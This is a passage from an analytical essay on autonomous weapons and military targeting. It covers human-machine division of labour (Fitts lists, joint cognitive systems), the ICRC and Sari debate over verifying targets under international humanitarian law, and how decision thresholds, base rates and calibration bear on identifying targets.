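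Parasuraman and his colleagues would choose the levels mainly by their effect on the operator. A designer asks whether a level overloads people, weakens their grasp of the situation, makes them complacent or lets their skills decay, and then considers how reliable the automation is and how serious a wrong decision would be. For a strike beside a village, the relevant measure is the software's reliability in the weather and terrain expected that day, because software that scores well on average could still score badly in snow.

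Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that this kind of model predicts enough. They agree with Kaber that models built on stages of human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that predictions have differed from observations in frustrating ways. The table also omits trust and teamwork, which matter too.

### Why the remaining work changes

Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who study how people work with automation, reject dividing tasks by comparing the strengths of people and machines. The title of their paper, *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* (Dekker and Woods, 2002), uses an old nickname for lists of those strengths, short for "men are better at, machines are better at". They object that giving one task to a machine also changes the tasks that people keep. People adapt their skills and routines to the machine, often in ways that nobody planned, so a comparison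 made beforehand no longer describes the work. Instead of asking "who does what?", Dekker and Woods would ask how to make people and machines get along together.

Suppose an analyst used to watch video of a village for hours. Most of it was dull, but she learned which lorry delivered water and when the children walked to school. Software now searches the video and sends her ten-second clips of possible launchers. She still decides whether each clip shows a launcher, but without the background knowledge that once helped her. She also now has to work out when the software is likely to be wrong.

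Maven's history fits this account. The programme was meant to relieve people of staring at screens, but it also required people to label thousands of pictures, notice that the algorithms were failing in Ukraine and arrange retraining at short notice. None of these tasks was on the list of things people did better, because no one had to do them before the software existed. Parasuraman and colleagues agree that automation changes human activity as well as replacing some of it, but they disagree with Dekker and Woods about whether a designer can foresee those changes well enough to plan for them stage by stage.

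Erik Hollnagel and Woods drew the practical conclusion in two books on joint cognitive systems, published in 2005 and 2006. A joint cognitive system is a group of people and machines that researchers study as one unit because they work together. The University of St Andrews' *Cognitive Systems Engineering* calls the central idea co-agency. For the launcher, the unit would include the software, the analyst, the operator, the legal adviser and the commander, along with the screens and messages that connect them. Asking whether perception or judgment was at fault may not help much if that unit strikes a pipe lorry because the software mislabelled it, the display didn't show that the label was uncertain and the adviser assumed that someone had checked.

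Bode takes a related idea further. She argues that when people work with AI, agency, or the ability to make choices and act, is distributed between them. This distributed agency arises from their interaction, so it can't be understood by studying either one alone. She places each working practice on a spectrum according to whether it leaves more room for human or machine agency. Time pressure and an excess of data can shift a practice towards machine agency even when the written procedure doesn't change. For instance, the operators of some air-defence systems have only seconds to authorise fire.

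Bode also points out that machine perception involves human choices from the start, because people select and label the data. Deciding that a launcher with its tubes removed still counts as "launcher" in the training pictures affects later strikes. This fits badly with a clean division in which machines perceive and people choose. But she doesn't say how to measure a position on her spectrum, so two observers could easily place the same practice at different points.

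### The same step as a set of dependencies

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and their colleagues developed interdependence analysis, a method that makes this way of thinking more concrete. The designer breaks a task into parts and lists the abilities each part requires. The designer then asks whether each person or machine that might do a part could do it reliably alone, alone but with some failures, only with help, or not at all. Finally, the designer asks what help other team members could give, and whether that help is essential or would only make the work faster or more reliable.

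Positive identification includes following the same vehicle when it passes behind trees. Tracking software can do this alone, but it sometimes picks up a different lorry on the other side. An operator who watched the vehicle go in could help by noticing that the one coming out is longer. To do this, the operator needs a display that shows the software lost track of the vehicle for eight seconds, instead of one that draws a smooth line through the trees. The operator also needs to know in advance that this tracker tends to swap vehicles at tree lines, and needs a way to return the tracker to the last certain sighting. Johnson and Bradshaw call these requirements observability, predictability and directability.

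Another part is checking that the launcher is still a working weapon and not an abandoned wreck. The software might recognise the launcher's shape perfectly and still not help with this. The operator may not know either, and may have to ask an intelligence officer in another building, who might not be able to reply before the attack.

The method can also reverse the roles. In snow, the operator could recognise the target while the software helps by pointing out differences between the current picture and the one in the file. A Fitts list does not allow this, because it assigns recognition to whichever side is better in general. The drawback is that a whole targeting cycle contains hundreds of dependencies, and somebody has to estimate how reliable the software and the people are for each one. Those estimates require the accuracy figures that critics of the list sometimes treat as irrelevant.

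### A defence of the list

De Winter and Dodou set out to explain why engineers were still citing the Fitts list after sixty years of criticism. They suggest reading it as a scientific theory that explains how designers have already divided work, rather than as instructions for dividing it. Read this way, its main claim is that people automate a function if a machine does it better and otherwise don't. De Winter and Dodou argue that this is plausible, simple, easy to understand and true of a great many systems, from aircraft to cars. A theory should leave things out, so ignoring fatigue, learning and organisational culture is not a serious flaw in the list.

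They also find fault with the alternatives. Accounts that stress partnership between people and machines give designers a broad view but no explicit answer about whether to automate a given function, and it is hard to see what observation could disprove these accounts.

Their best evidence is that the 1951 report, which they think critics cite more often than they read, already contained much of the later criticism a few pages away from the list. The report expressed doubt that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over when one broke down. It stated that controllers could not make intelligent decisions in an emergency unless they had understood the traffic shortly beforehand. It also predicted that pilots who relied on the autopilot would lose some of their skill at flying by hand, and it called for giving people active work.

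This shows that Fitts and his colleagues weren't naive, but it gives less support to a division of labour in war. A commander can't use a theory about what designers tend to automate to judge whether they were right to automate it. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) adds a reason for suspicion. It describes how the field, from its beginnings, tried to make people perform more reliably, like the machines they were compared with. Such a comparison tends to favour whatever is easy to score, and counting recognised tanks is much easier than scoring an analyst's knowledge of a village.

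Maven is also an awkward case for the theory, because the American military kept automating recognition while its software was scoring 60 per cent against the soldiers' 84. De Winter and Dodou could reply that they count speed and cost as part of performance, and that the software was much faster. That is a fair answer, but if "better" covers accuracy, speed and cost, almost any decision to automate will fit the theory, which makes it nearly as hard to refute as the theories of partnership they criticise. Fitts himself was less attached to the list than his defenders, and in 1962 he called it "trivial and somewhat misleading".

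### What a reviewer would measure

A reviewer who accepts the Fitts approach would give people and software the same images, taken in the terrain and weather where the force expects to fight, and the same amount of time to examine them. The results should include false alarms as well as misses, with separate scores for snow, jungle, damaged vehicles and decoys. The reviewer would repeat the test after every software update and every move to a new region, since a score from Afghanistan may be a poor guide to performance in the Philippines.

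A test based on the scheme of stages and levels would focus on the operators. One group might see the whole scene and another only the cropped image with its label. The reviewer would record how busy the operators are, how well they can describe what is happening around the vehicle and how often they accept a false match. Some months later, the reviewer would test them again with the software switched off to see whether they could still recognise a launcher.

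Under Hollnagel and Woods's approach, a reviewer would test the whole team, people and software together, from first detection to final decision. The reviewer would plant errors, such as labelling a pipe lorry as a launcher, and count how many led to an order to fire. Running the same cases without the software would show whether it had reduced wrongful attacks or only made the team faster. Interdependence analysis would help explain the failures by checking whether the operator could see that the tracker had lost the vehicle, knew what that meant and had time to respond.

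Bode's account suggests continuing to measure after the system enters service, because the balance between people and machines can shift without anyone deciding that it should. If an operator rejected one match in ten in January but only one in five hundred by June, the software may have become much better, or the operator may have stopped looking closely. A reviewer could find out which by giving the matches the operator accepted to analysts who have never seen the software's labels.

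## Can identifying a target be separated from judging it lawful?

A reviewer can count how often software mislabels a lorry carrying pipes as a rocket launcher, but the count doesn't show whether applying that label also amounts to judging the lorry a lawful target. If it does, machines are already doing some of the work that the proposal reserves for people. The ICRC thinks armed forces can keep identifying a target separate from judging it lawful, but Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, argues that they cannot once a weapon finds its own targets.

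### What the ICRC reserves for people

The ICRC accepts that machines may carry out "certain technical tasks", but it reserves judgments of lawfulness for people, including whether an object is a military objective. It says people must also assess whether the machine's processes are good enough for the attack to comply with the law. The ICRC reasons that because states and armed groups are abstract entities, the law can work only through what people decide and do. It adds that the rules require judgments about circumstances and values that no formula fully captures, such as whether an army is still using a borrowed civilian vehicle to carry soldiers.

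Autonomous weapons complicate this position because nobody intervenes between activation and the strike, so people must make all their judgments before or at activation. The ICRC therefore treats each strike as an attack that begins at activation. It cites a landmine treaty that applies several of the usual rules on attacks when a soldier lays the mine. The commander who activates the weapon must ensure that every strike it might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes.

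The ICRC's test is stricter than asking whether the average strike would be acceptable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the launcher is equally likely to be in any of ten places. In nine of them a strike would endanger no civilians, but in the tenth, beside a clinic, planners expect it to kill eight. The average is 0.8 deaths, which a commander might accept for a launcher. But if eight deaths would be excessive, planners would have to remove the tenth place from the weapon's area before activating it to meet the ICRC's test. In the ICRC's view, planners can assess a strike in advance only under strict limits of this kind.

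### The four parts of verification

The duty to verify a target is one of the precautions in Additional Protocol I, and it falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Sari divides this duty into four parts:

- **Gathering information** about the possible target and its surroundings. For the launcher near the village, this might mean drone video and a report from an informant.
- **Assessing reliability**, for example by checking how old the report is and whether the informant has been right before.
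- **Legal characterisation**, which means deciding whether the thing described counts as a military objective. A working launcher in enemy service does.
- **Individuation**, which means confirming that the vehicle about to be struck is the one to which all of this applies.

The treaty expressly states only the legal characterisation. Sari derives the rest from the ordinary meaning of "verify", the drafting history and military practice. For instance, the drafters gave separate duties to those who launch an attack because earlier observations might prove partly wrong or out of date. The American military's law manual lists reviewing the accuracy and reliability of the information first among feasible precautions.

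Fact and law are hard to separate in this scheme. A crew that mistakes a lorry for the launcher makes a factual error, but it also wrongly classifies a civilian vehicle as a military objective. Sari therefore asks which of the four parts the ICRC means to keep for people. A machine that compares sensor data with a target profile, to a set level of confidence, is gathering information and assessing its reliability. The law requires both as part of verification, so the comparison falls under the legal duty even if it is called "technical".

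### Why activation comes too early

Sari then argues that the attacker has to verify the particular object the weapon will strike. An attacker can know that rocket launchers as a class are military objectives without knowing whether the shape on the screen is a launcher or a lorry. The treaty's wording is "the objectives to be attacked", and a 1958 draft already required attackers to make sure their objectives were "duly identified".

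He also relies on judgments of the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In *Strugar*, a case about the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik, the judges did not accept as a defence the bare claim that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. They looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. In *Dragomir Milošević*, the appeals judges held that the general character of an area does not make attacks there lawful, and that an attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants case by case.

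These judgments support Sari's view of what attackers must verify better than his view of when they must verify it. The judges were reviewing past attacks, and neither decision depended on a weapon picking its own targets. Still, his conclusion about timing follows fairly directly. When the commander activates a weapon to search for launchers, it has not yet found a vehicle, so there is no particular target to verify. The commander can decide at that stage that launchers are military objectives, but a particular target can be singled out only once the weapon finds something, and the duty to verify lasts until then.

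The commander also cannot solve the problem by identifying the vehicle first, because the weapon would then have nothing left to select. The June 2026 draft text from the United Nations talks excludes a system from its description of autonomous weapons when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets. So on Sari's account, a commander who lets an autonomous weapon select the target cannot finish verifying that target before activation.

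### Does proportionality also have to wait?

Sari extends the argument to proportionality. He says the rule applies to attacks on a specific military objective, so it cannot apply until someone or something has selected one. Without a target, commanders cannot assess either the expected civilian harm or the military advantage. Attacking a launcher in a barn beside an occupied house would put far more people at risk than attacking one in an open field, and destroying one of them might matter much more to the war than destroying the other. He concludes that when a weapon selects the target, the proportionality rule applies only after activation. Commanders also cannot fully meet the duty to minimise harm before then. If the weapon chooses between several targets, they cannot fully meet the duty to prefer the least dangerous of those offering a similar advantage either.

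Sari is convincing about the practical difficulty, but his claim that the proportionality rule does not yet apply seems too strong. The rule concerns *expected* harm and *anticipated* advantage, and people can have expectations about a launcher they haven't found. The ICRC gives the example of a force that sends loitering weapons against enemy radars as part of a larger air attack on an air-defence system. The commander can anticipate what destroying any of those radars would contribute to the whole attack. Civilian harm is harder to forecast because it depends heavily on where the radar is. Even so, it would be odd if releasing a weapon over a crowded town raised no question of proportionality until the weapon had found a target. Sari does insist that commanders remain bound to comply with the rule after activation.

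### The Harpy and the SPICE-250

Sari uses two cases modelled on Israeli weapons to show how people and machines might share verification. In the case of the Harpy, a loitering munition that seeks out and attacks radars, people complete the legal characterisation before launch by deciding that active hostile air-defence radars are military objectives. The weapon then completes the individuation by identifying a particular emitter as one of those radars.

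The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb with a camera. According to its manufacturer, Rafael, its software learns the characteristics of a type of target before the strike and looks for them as the bomb approaches. Normally a pilot assigns a particular target to each bomb. Rafael has said that each user's policy and rules of engagement determine whether a bomb may attack something else if it can't find that target. It has also said that automatic selection of a second target might become an upgrade. The division of decisions between person and machine can therefore change without anyone designing a new weapon.

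Sari imagines a freer version that searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns in unknown positions. It ranks the vehicles it finds, divides the attack among them, tracks each chosen vehicle and confirms the match before striking.

| Part of verification | Harpy | Weapon modelled on the SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People supply the signatures and the search area; the machine senses emissions | People supply the profiles and the search area; the machine searches with its camera |
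| Assessing reliability | People set the required certainty; the machine scores each emission against the library | People set the required certainty; the machine scores each vehicle against learned features |
| Legal characterisation | People, before launch | People, before launch, unless the software changes its own profiles |
| Individuation | The machine, just before it strikes | The machine, which also ranks targets and must keep track of the chosen one |

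The Harpy's share of the duty is small for two reasons. People define the target category by its hostile emissions, and the weapon recognises targets by those same emissions. It also dives as soon as it has a match, so it doesn't have to track a vehicle through traffic or behind trees. The second weapon does, and if it starts tracking the wrong vehicle along the way, its earlier identification is useless.

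The larger difference is that the second weapon relies on proxy features. The commander approves "self-propelled guns", but the software looks for patterns that accompanied that label in its training images, perhaps tracks and a long barrel. Suppose a tracked drilling rig with its mast lowered fits the pattern. The software classifies the rig as a gun and, because the commander has approved guns, treats it as a military objective. The commander defined the category in words, but the weapon strikes whatever fits the software's version of it, which may differ in ways nobody has noticed. How well the machine applies the commander's legal judgment depends on how closely the learned features match the facts that matter in law.

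This problem also applies to the Harpy to some extent. An emission shows that a radar is transmitting, but not that destroying it would bring a definite military advantage, though the advantage is seldom in doubt for an active air-defence radar. A gun's shape is weaker evidence of that advantage, because the gun looks the same after its crew has abandoned it.

Sari also raises the possibility that the weapon could adjust its own profiles or its required level of certainty, in which case it would be partly remaking the legal characterisation as well as applying it. Rafael's description of learning before the strike doesn't establish that the SPICE-250 does this. The ICRC would probably reject such a weapon anyway, because it equates using a weapon whose effects the commander cannot predict with firing blind.

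### Three ways out

If legal work remains after activation, someone or something has to do it. Sari sees three options, and all of them have a cost.

A force can return the decision to a person. The weapon finds a possible launcher and sends its sensor data to an operator, who judges the risk to the nearby houses and approves or refuses the strike. Sari accepts that this is possible but expects it to slow the attack, and the launcher may drive away before the operator decides. The operator also needs a working link that carries enough of the scene to judge the risk properly, although one reason for using autonomous weapons is that they can operate where communications have failed. And if the operator must approve each strike, the weapon is arguably no longer selecting its own targets.

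Alternatively, the force can delegate the assessment to the weapon. This keeps the attack fast, but Sari thinks current AI isn't sophisticated enough to make the contextual and value-based judgments that proportionality requires. Better engineering also wouldn't settle the experts' disagreement over how many deaths are acceptable.

The remaining option is to program the weapon to break off as soon as it detects anything civilian that a strike might harm, so that it never has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Sari warns that this would severely limit the weapon's usefulness. A launcher parked at the edge of the village would be safe for as long as it stayed there, and an enemy who learned the rule could exploit it. He adds that a weapon may sometimes be able to avoid all risk to civilians, but that avoiding all risk to civilian property, such as the farmer's barn, will be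 harder. Compliance would also depend on perception, since a weapon that fails to detect the family in the next house will not break off.

### How the ICRC can answer

The ICRC could reply that it reserves for people the judgment about the attack, not every act of recognition within it. At activation, the commander judges that anything the weapon can strike in this area during these hours will be a lawful target, and that the weapon recognises such targets well enough to rely on. The machine then applies a decision that a person has already made. Sari's analysis supports part of this reply, since in both his cases people complete the legal characterisation before launch.

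The reply's weakness is that the commander has judged only a category and a machine, while Sari thinks the law requires the commander to judge the vehicle itself. But the duty is to do everything feasible, not to guarantee a result. In an empty desert, choosing a well-tested weapon against air-defence radars might meet that duty. The two accounts would then probably allow the same attack and differ only in how they describe it.

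The ICRC and Sari disagree about activating the weapon near the village. The ICRC would want the commander to refuse, because some foreseeable strikes could kill civilians in numbers nobody has weighed. Sari would allow activation if the weapon, or an operator receiving its reports, could make the remaining assessments to the standard the law sets for people.

The ICRC's account of precautions also fits awkwardly with its view that people must make these assessments at activation. The ICRC holds that advance instructions are not sufficient precautions on their own, because attackers must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. It therefore wants weapons that a person can monitor and deactivate in time. But a supervisor who decides whether to stop a strike is making a legal assessment after activation. If the weapon acts too fast for the supervisor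 or is out of contact, no person makes that assessment. Sari at least recognises that it still has to be made.

The ICRC has the better argument on speed. Sari holds that if people can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than a machine, the law requires their involvement, other things being equal. But he also thinks human checking may sometimes take so long that the military advantage almost disappears. A force could then delegate all four parts of verification, provided that the machine can identify targets with enough certainty (national manuals differ on the standard) and that the military benefit outweighs the likely humanitarian harm. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon can't excuse a failure to take precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. Without a rule like this, an army could make human checking infeasible by buying weapons too fast for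 people to check.

### Do the law's agents have to be human?

This dispute reflects a disagreement about who or what may carry out the rules. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) found three views among states and experts in their report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, also titled *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. Some hold that people must make the decisions and judgments the rules demand. Others think that avoiding unlawful effects matters more than who or what avoids them, so machines could in theory take over some of the work. An intermediate view holds that only people are responsible, but that they may, and perhaps must, rely on machines when doing so is more likely to prevent unlawful harm.

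Sari is close to the intermediate view. He accepts that the law of targeting imposes its obligations on people, but finds nothing in the rule on verification that prevents them from using machines to fulfil it. Similarly, a driver must obey the speed limit and may use a device that limits the car's speed. Sari also notes that the French version of the treaty, unlike the English and the Spanish, uses a phrase that is not confined to natural persons. This is weak evidence, because it hardly suggests that the drafters had machines in mind in 1977.

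Sari has a better argument about doubt. The treaty requires attackers, when in doubt, to presume that a person is a civilian, and to make a similar presumption about objects normally used for civilian purposes. Some lawyers, including Damian Copeland, think that words such as "doubt" presuppose a human mind. Sari replies that a weapon does what the presumption requires if it holds its fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level. That is true only if its confidence is reliably low in the cases that ought to cause doubt. A person might hesitate if children were climbing on the supposed launcher, but software that classifies vehicles only by shape could still assign high confidence to the target.

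International documents have so far left this question open. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac point out that the statute of the International Criminal Court applies only to natural persons, but this determines whom the court can punish, not who may carry out each step of verification. In 2019, the states in the United Nations talks agreed that people must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons. That doesn't settle the question either, because people can be responsible for a task they have handed to a machine. The draft text of June 2026 calls for "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". As Sari observes, this could mean that a person must make every legal assessment, or only that a person must be responsible for it.

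### Could any autonomous weapon comply?

Sari argues, against the ICRC, that if machines may never make legal assessments, and individuation is part of a legal assessment that only the machine can complete, then no autonomous weapon can ever be lawful. The ICRC does not accept that conclusion. It wants to ban weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest.

Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, do accept it. They regard modern warfare as an exercise of executive power by states against individuals, and argue that, like other uses of such power, it should be subject to basic principles of administrative law, above all the duty to exercise proper discretion. In ordinary government, this duty typically requires an official to consider the case at hand and be willing to depart from a general policy. A target profile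 is a general policy that nobody reconsiders when the case arises. On this view, a more accurate profile doesn't help, because the fault lies in deciding beforehand.

The argument explains why someone might object even to a machine that makes no mistakes, but it depends on bringing administrative law into war, where soldiers have long killed people they knew almost nothing about. It could also make many existing weapons unlawful. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that a broad definition of autonomous weapons already covers anti-radiation missiles, defensive guns and many loitering munitions. Michael Schmitt, replying to Human Rights Watch, argued that weapons unable to meet the legal standards are already unlawful, even without a treaty banning them. If he is right, and if no autonomous weapon can comply, then navies have been breaking the law by using the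 Phalanx for more than forty years. Hardly any state seems to believe that, although long practice doesn't prove that a weapon is lawful. Sari adds that the draft text in the United Nations talks prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the others, which would make no sense if all of them were unlawful.

Lieblich and Benvenisti's reasoning may support a narrower conclusion than they draw. If the duty of discretion arises because a state is using power against individuals, it applies most strongly to weapons that kill people. It is less clear why the duty would apply to a ship's gun that shoots down an incoming missile, since the target is not a person.

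*Programmed to Obey* (2025), a law review article, defends human discretion on other grounds. The law permits attacks on legitimate targets but does not require them, so people can show more restraint than the rules demand. The article treats this capacity as central to the regulation of war, and as a reason to object to autonomous weapons even if they followed the rules better than people do. Suppose the weapon correctly identifies the launcher in an empty field on the night before a truce, with its crew asleep beside it. The strike may well be lawful, but an operator might still choose not to attack. The commander who activated the weapon that morning could also have held back, but may not have known that a truce was coming.

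## Who decides how certain the machine must be?

Before most strikes, nobody is quite sure what the target is. Software compares a vehicle with a target profile, such as that of a launcher, and produces a score, often between 0 and 1. Someone has to choose the decision threshold, the score above which the force treats the match as an identification. This is more than a technical choice because it affects how many lorries the force will hit by mistake for each launcher it destroys.

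### From a score to an identification

Suppose the software scores five vehicles near the village (the numbers are invented). It gives 0.97 to a launcher in the open, 0.81 to the lorry carrying pipes, 0.74 to a second launcher under a camouflage net, 0.35 to a bus and 0.08 to a tractor. With the threshold at 0.7, the software labels both launchers and the lorry as launchers. Raising the threshold to 0.9 excludes the lorry but also misses the launcher under the net. No threshold sorts all five correctly, because the lorry scores higher than the hidden launcher. Moving the threshold only trades false alarms for misses, though a better picture or better software might separate the two vehicles.

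How to make that exchange depends on how bad each mistake is. Let p be the probability that a vehicle is a valid target. A force that strikes is wrong with probability 1 − p, and a force that holds fire is wrong with probability p. Striking therefore has the lower expected cost when

(1 − p) × C(wrong strike) < p × C(wrongly holding fire)

which rearranges to

p > C(wrong strike) / [C(wrong strike) + C(wrongly holding fire)]

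The threshold depends only on how many times worse a wrong strike is than a missed launcher. If hitting a civilian lorry is nine times as bad as letting a launcher escape, the force should strike only when the probability that the vehicle is a launcher is above 0.90. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.99. Anyone who sets a threshold of 0.80 is therefore treating a wrong strike as four times as bad as a missed launcher, whether or not they have thought about it.

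No sensor can measure that ratio, which compares the people in the lorry with the people in the towns within rocket range. A commander who expects the launcher to fire tonight may choose a lower ratio than one who thinks it has run out of rockets. The rule also assumes that the force must strike or hold fire at once. If a drone can circle and look again, delaying the decision may be better than either, and the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target also favours delay.

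### Values inside a factual judgment

Philosophers of science call this problem inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We want stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

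Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept any hypothesis, because they can report a probability and leave the decision to others. In the very similar proposal to divide perception from judgment, the software reports a probability of 0.93 and the commander decides whether that is enough. Rudner had already objected that reporting a probability means accepting a hypothesis about what the probability is. Reporting is also not always practical in targeting. An autonomous weapon out of contact can't report to anyone, and software that searches thousands of vehicles can't pass every score to an officer, so someone has to choose a cut-off in advance.

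Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), found value judgments at earlier stages too. Pathologists studying whether dioxin causes cancer in rats had to decide whether borderline slides of liver tissue showed tumours, and either choice made one kind of error more likely. People who label training pictures face a similar choice with a blurred vehicle. If they call it a launcher, the software will tend to raise more false alarms, and if they don't, it will tend to miss more launchers. Some of the trade-off is therefore built into the score before any commander sees it. Developers can reduce the problem by having several people label each picture and setting aside any they disagree about, though the software then learns less about the vehicles that are hard to recognise.

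### Why most identifications can be wrong

The probability in the cost rule also depends on the base rate, the share of real launchers among everything the software examines. Suppose a region contains 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers. The software detects 95 per cent of the launchers and mistakes 2 per cent of the other vehicles for launchers. It therefore identifies 95 real launchers and 198 of the 9,900 other vehicles as launchers. Only 32 per cent of these identifications are right, even though the software has classified about 98 per cent of all the vehicles correctly.

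If the false-alarm rate falls to 0.1 per cent and the software still detects 95 launchers, it picks out about ten wrong vehicles, and 91 per cent of its identifications are right. Raising the threshold on the same software would reduce false alarms, but it would also reduce detection. If detection fell to 60 per cent, about 86 per cent of the identifications would be right and the software would miss 40 launchers.

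If a false alarm is judged nine times as bad as a missed target, an average certainty of 91 per cent seems sufficient, but the standard applies to each vehicle. Vehicles just above the threshold are less likely than average to be targets, so some of them would probably fail. If a false alarm is judged 99 times as bad, meeting the standard even on average would allow only about one false alarm among the 9,900 other vehicles. Such a low rate is also hard to demonstrate. To be 95 per cent confident that the software makes fewer than one false alarm per 10,000 vehicles, testers would have to show it about 30,000 non-targets without a mistake, and those vehicles would have to resemble the ones in the region.

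The base rate can change during a campaign. If the enemy withdraws 90 of the 100 launchers, the better software, with its false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, finds nine or ten of those that remain and still misidentifies about ten other vehicles as launchers. Slightly under half of its identifications are now right, even though the software is the same. Destroying the launchers has the same effect, so a weapon that performed well in the first week may be much less reliable by the fourth.

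*Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), a post by the law professor Charles Trumbull on the blog Articles of War, describes a hypothetical weapon that recognises 99 per cent of enemy armoured vehicles but also mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. Trumbull suggests using it at night, when children are unlikely to be on a bus, and programming it to stay at least 500 feet from schools, where buses usually park. The first step makes a mistake less likely to harm children, and the second reduces the number of buses the weapon examines, but neither makes the software better at recognising buses. Both seem sensible, but a force that tested the weapon in daylight would need to test it again in the dark.

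### When a score of 0.9 doesn't mean 90 per cent

The cost rule needs a probability, and a score is a probability only if the software is well calibrated. This means that about 90 of every 100 vehicles scoring about 0.9 should be launchers. Developers can check this by grouping test vehicles by score and counting the launchers in each group. If only 70 in 100 are launchers in the 0.9 group, they can lower that group's scores to about 0.7.

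That adjustment may not hold in a new place. Suppose the developers calibrated the software on pictures in which half the vehicles were launchers, and for every nine launchers that scored 0.9, one other vehicle did too. In the region described above, other vehicles outnumber launchers by 99 to 1. For every nine launchers that score 0.9 there, 99 other vehicles do too, so the chance that a vehicle with that score is a launcher is 9 in 108, or about 8 per cent. Developers could correct for this if they knew the local base rate, but the force is still trying to find out how many launchers are hidden in the region.

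Unfamiliar objects cause errors that no such correction can fix. Many classifiers divide a total score of 100 per cent among the categories they were trained on. If those are launchers, lorries and buses, the software has no "none of these" category for a drilling rig, and it may score the rig highly as a launcher only because the rig looks even less like a bus. Trumbull adds that a weapon that keeps learning after activation may change its behaviour without human input. The calibration measured in testing would then describe an earlier version of the weapon.

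### How much doubt does the law allow?

Additional Protocol I requires attackers to presume civilian status in case of doubt, but it doesn't define how much doubt triggers the presumption. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) recounts that the drafters rejected an amendment that would have kept the presumption until there were reasonable grounds to suppose that the person was about to commit a hostile act. Schmitt and Schauss argue that the treaty can't forbid attacks whenever any doubt exists, since that would contradict how states have long fought.

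Sari compares the standards that states and commentators have used since then. The table's last column gives the nearest number, where there is one.

| Source | Standard | Nearest number |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC commentary on the treaty | Even slight doubt requires the attacker to seek more information | Close to 100 per cent |
| United Kingdom | The target gets the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial" | None |
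| Norway | It must be more likely than not that the target is lawful | Above 50 per cent |
| France and Spain | "Reasonable certainty" | None, but presumably well above 50 per cent |
| United States | An honest belief in good faith, based on more than speculation | None |

Many lawyers reject the ICRC commentary's standard as unrealistic, because intelligence in war is rarely complete. The British standard is also looser than it first appears, because under the manual the rule on doubt does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops or preserve the military situation. A doubt that counts as substantial on a quiet day might therefore not count as substantial during a battle.

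Until 2023, the US Defense Department's law of war manual denied that any legal presumption of civilian status existed. One reason, quoted by Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts in Articles of War's *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer*, was that a presumption could encourage defenders to ignore their duty to keep military objectives apart from civilians. The department's general counsel, Caroline Krass, announced the 2023 reversal in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*. Commanders now have a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

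The revised manual still permits an attack despite some doubt if the commander acts in good faith and takes feasible precautions. Michael Schmitt, in *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack* (Articles of War, 2023), quotes its list of circumstances that may bear on what is reasonable: the time and resources available, the risk to civilians from a mistake, the risk to friendly forces and the expected military advantage. These fit fairly well with the rule of weighing the harm of a wrong strike against the harm of holding fire. Risk to civilians makes a wrong strike worse, while risk to friendly forces and a large military advantage make holding fire worse. Time and resources affect whether the force can look again. The manual therefore lists most of what someone would need to set a threshold, but leaves the commander to judge how to weigh these factors.

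### A standard that varies with the stakes

Schmitt and Schauss go further and write a formula, though they warn against applying it mechanically and think it impossible to put an exact value on the effect of an attack. Their main idea is that attackers may accept more uncertainty when a target is more valuable. In simplified notation, an attack is lawful as far as identification is concerned if

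V × T × K × N > H × (1 − T) × K

V is the value of the effect the attacker wants, T the probability that the identification is right, K the probability that the attack destroys what it hits, and N the strength of the link between that destruction and the desired effect. H is the value placed on the harm if the target turns out to be civilian. K can differ between the two sides, for instance if a supposed bunker is really an ordinary house. If it is the same, it cancels, and the formula becomes

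T > H / (H + V × N)

This is the cost rule again, with V × N as the cost of wrongly holding fire. In an invented example, H is 9 and V is 10. If the enemy can easily replace the launcher, so that N is 0.1, the attacker needs to be 90 per cent sure. If destroying it would certainly end the rocket fire, N is 1 and the required certainty falls to about 47 per cent, so the attacker could strike a vehicle that was more likely than not to be civilian.

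That result would breach the Norwegian standard. It is also hard to reconcile with any presumption of civilian status, including the one Schmitt and two colleagues urged the Pentagon to recognise in 2016, which would apply wherever most of the evidence pointed to civilian status. Schmitt and Schauss do accept a minimum, that an attacker may not act on mere speculation, but a probability of 47 per cent is well above that.

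The law professor Adil Haque proposes a higher minimum. In his view, the evidence that a person is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence that they are not, however valuable the target. Above that minimum, the required certainty rises quickly as the target's military value falls, because he thinks mistakenly killing an innocent person is worse than mistakenly sparing a dangerous one. Schmitt and Schauss object that this brings philosophy into the law. But their own formula also needs a value for H, which the law doesn't supply, so they haven't avoided the moral question, which Haque at least answers explicitly.

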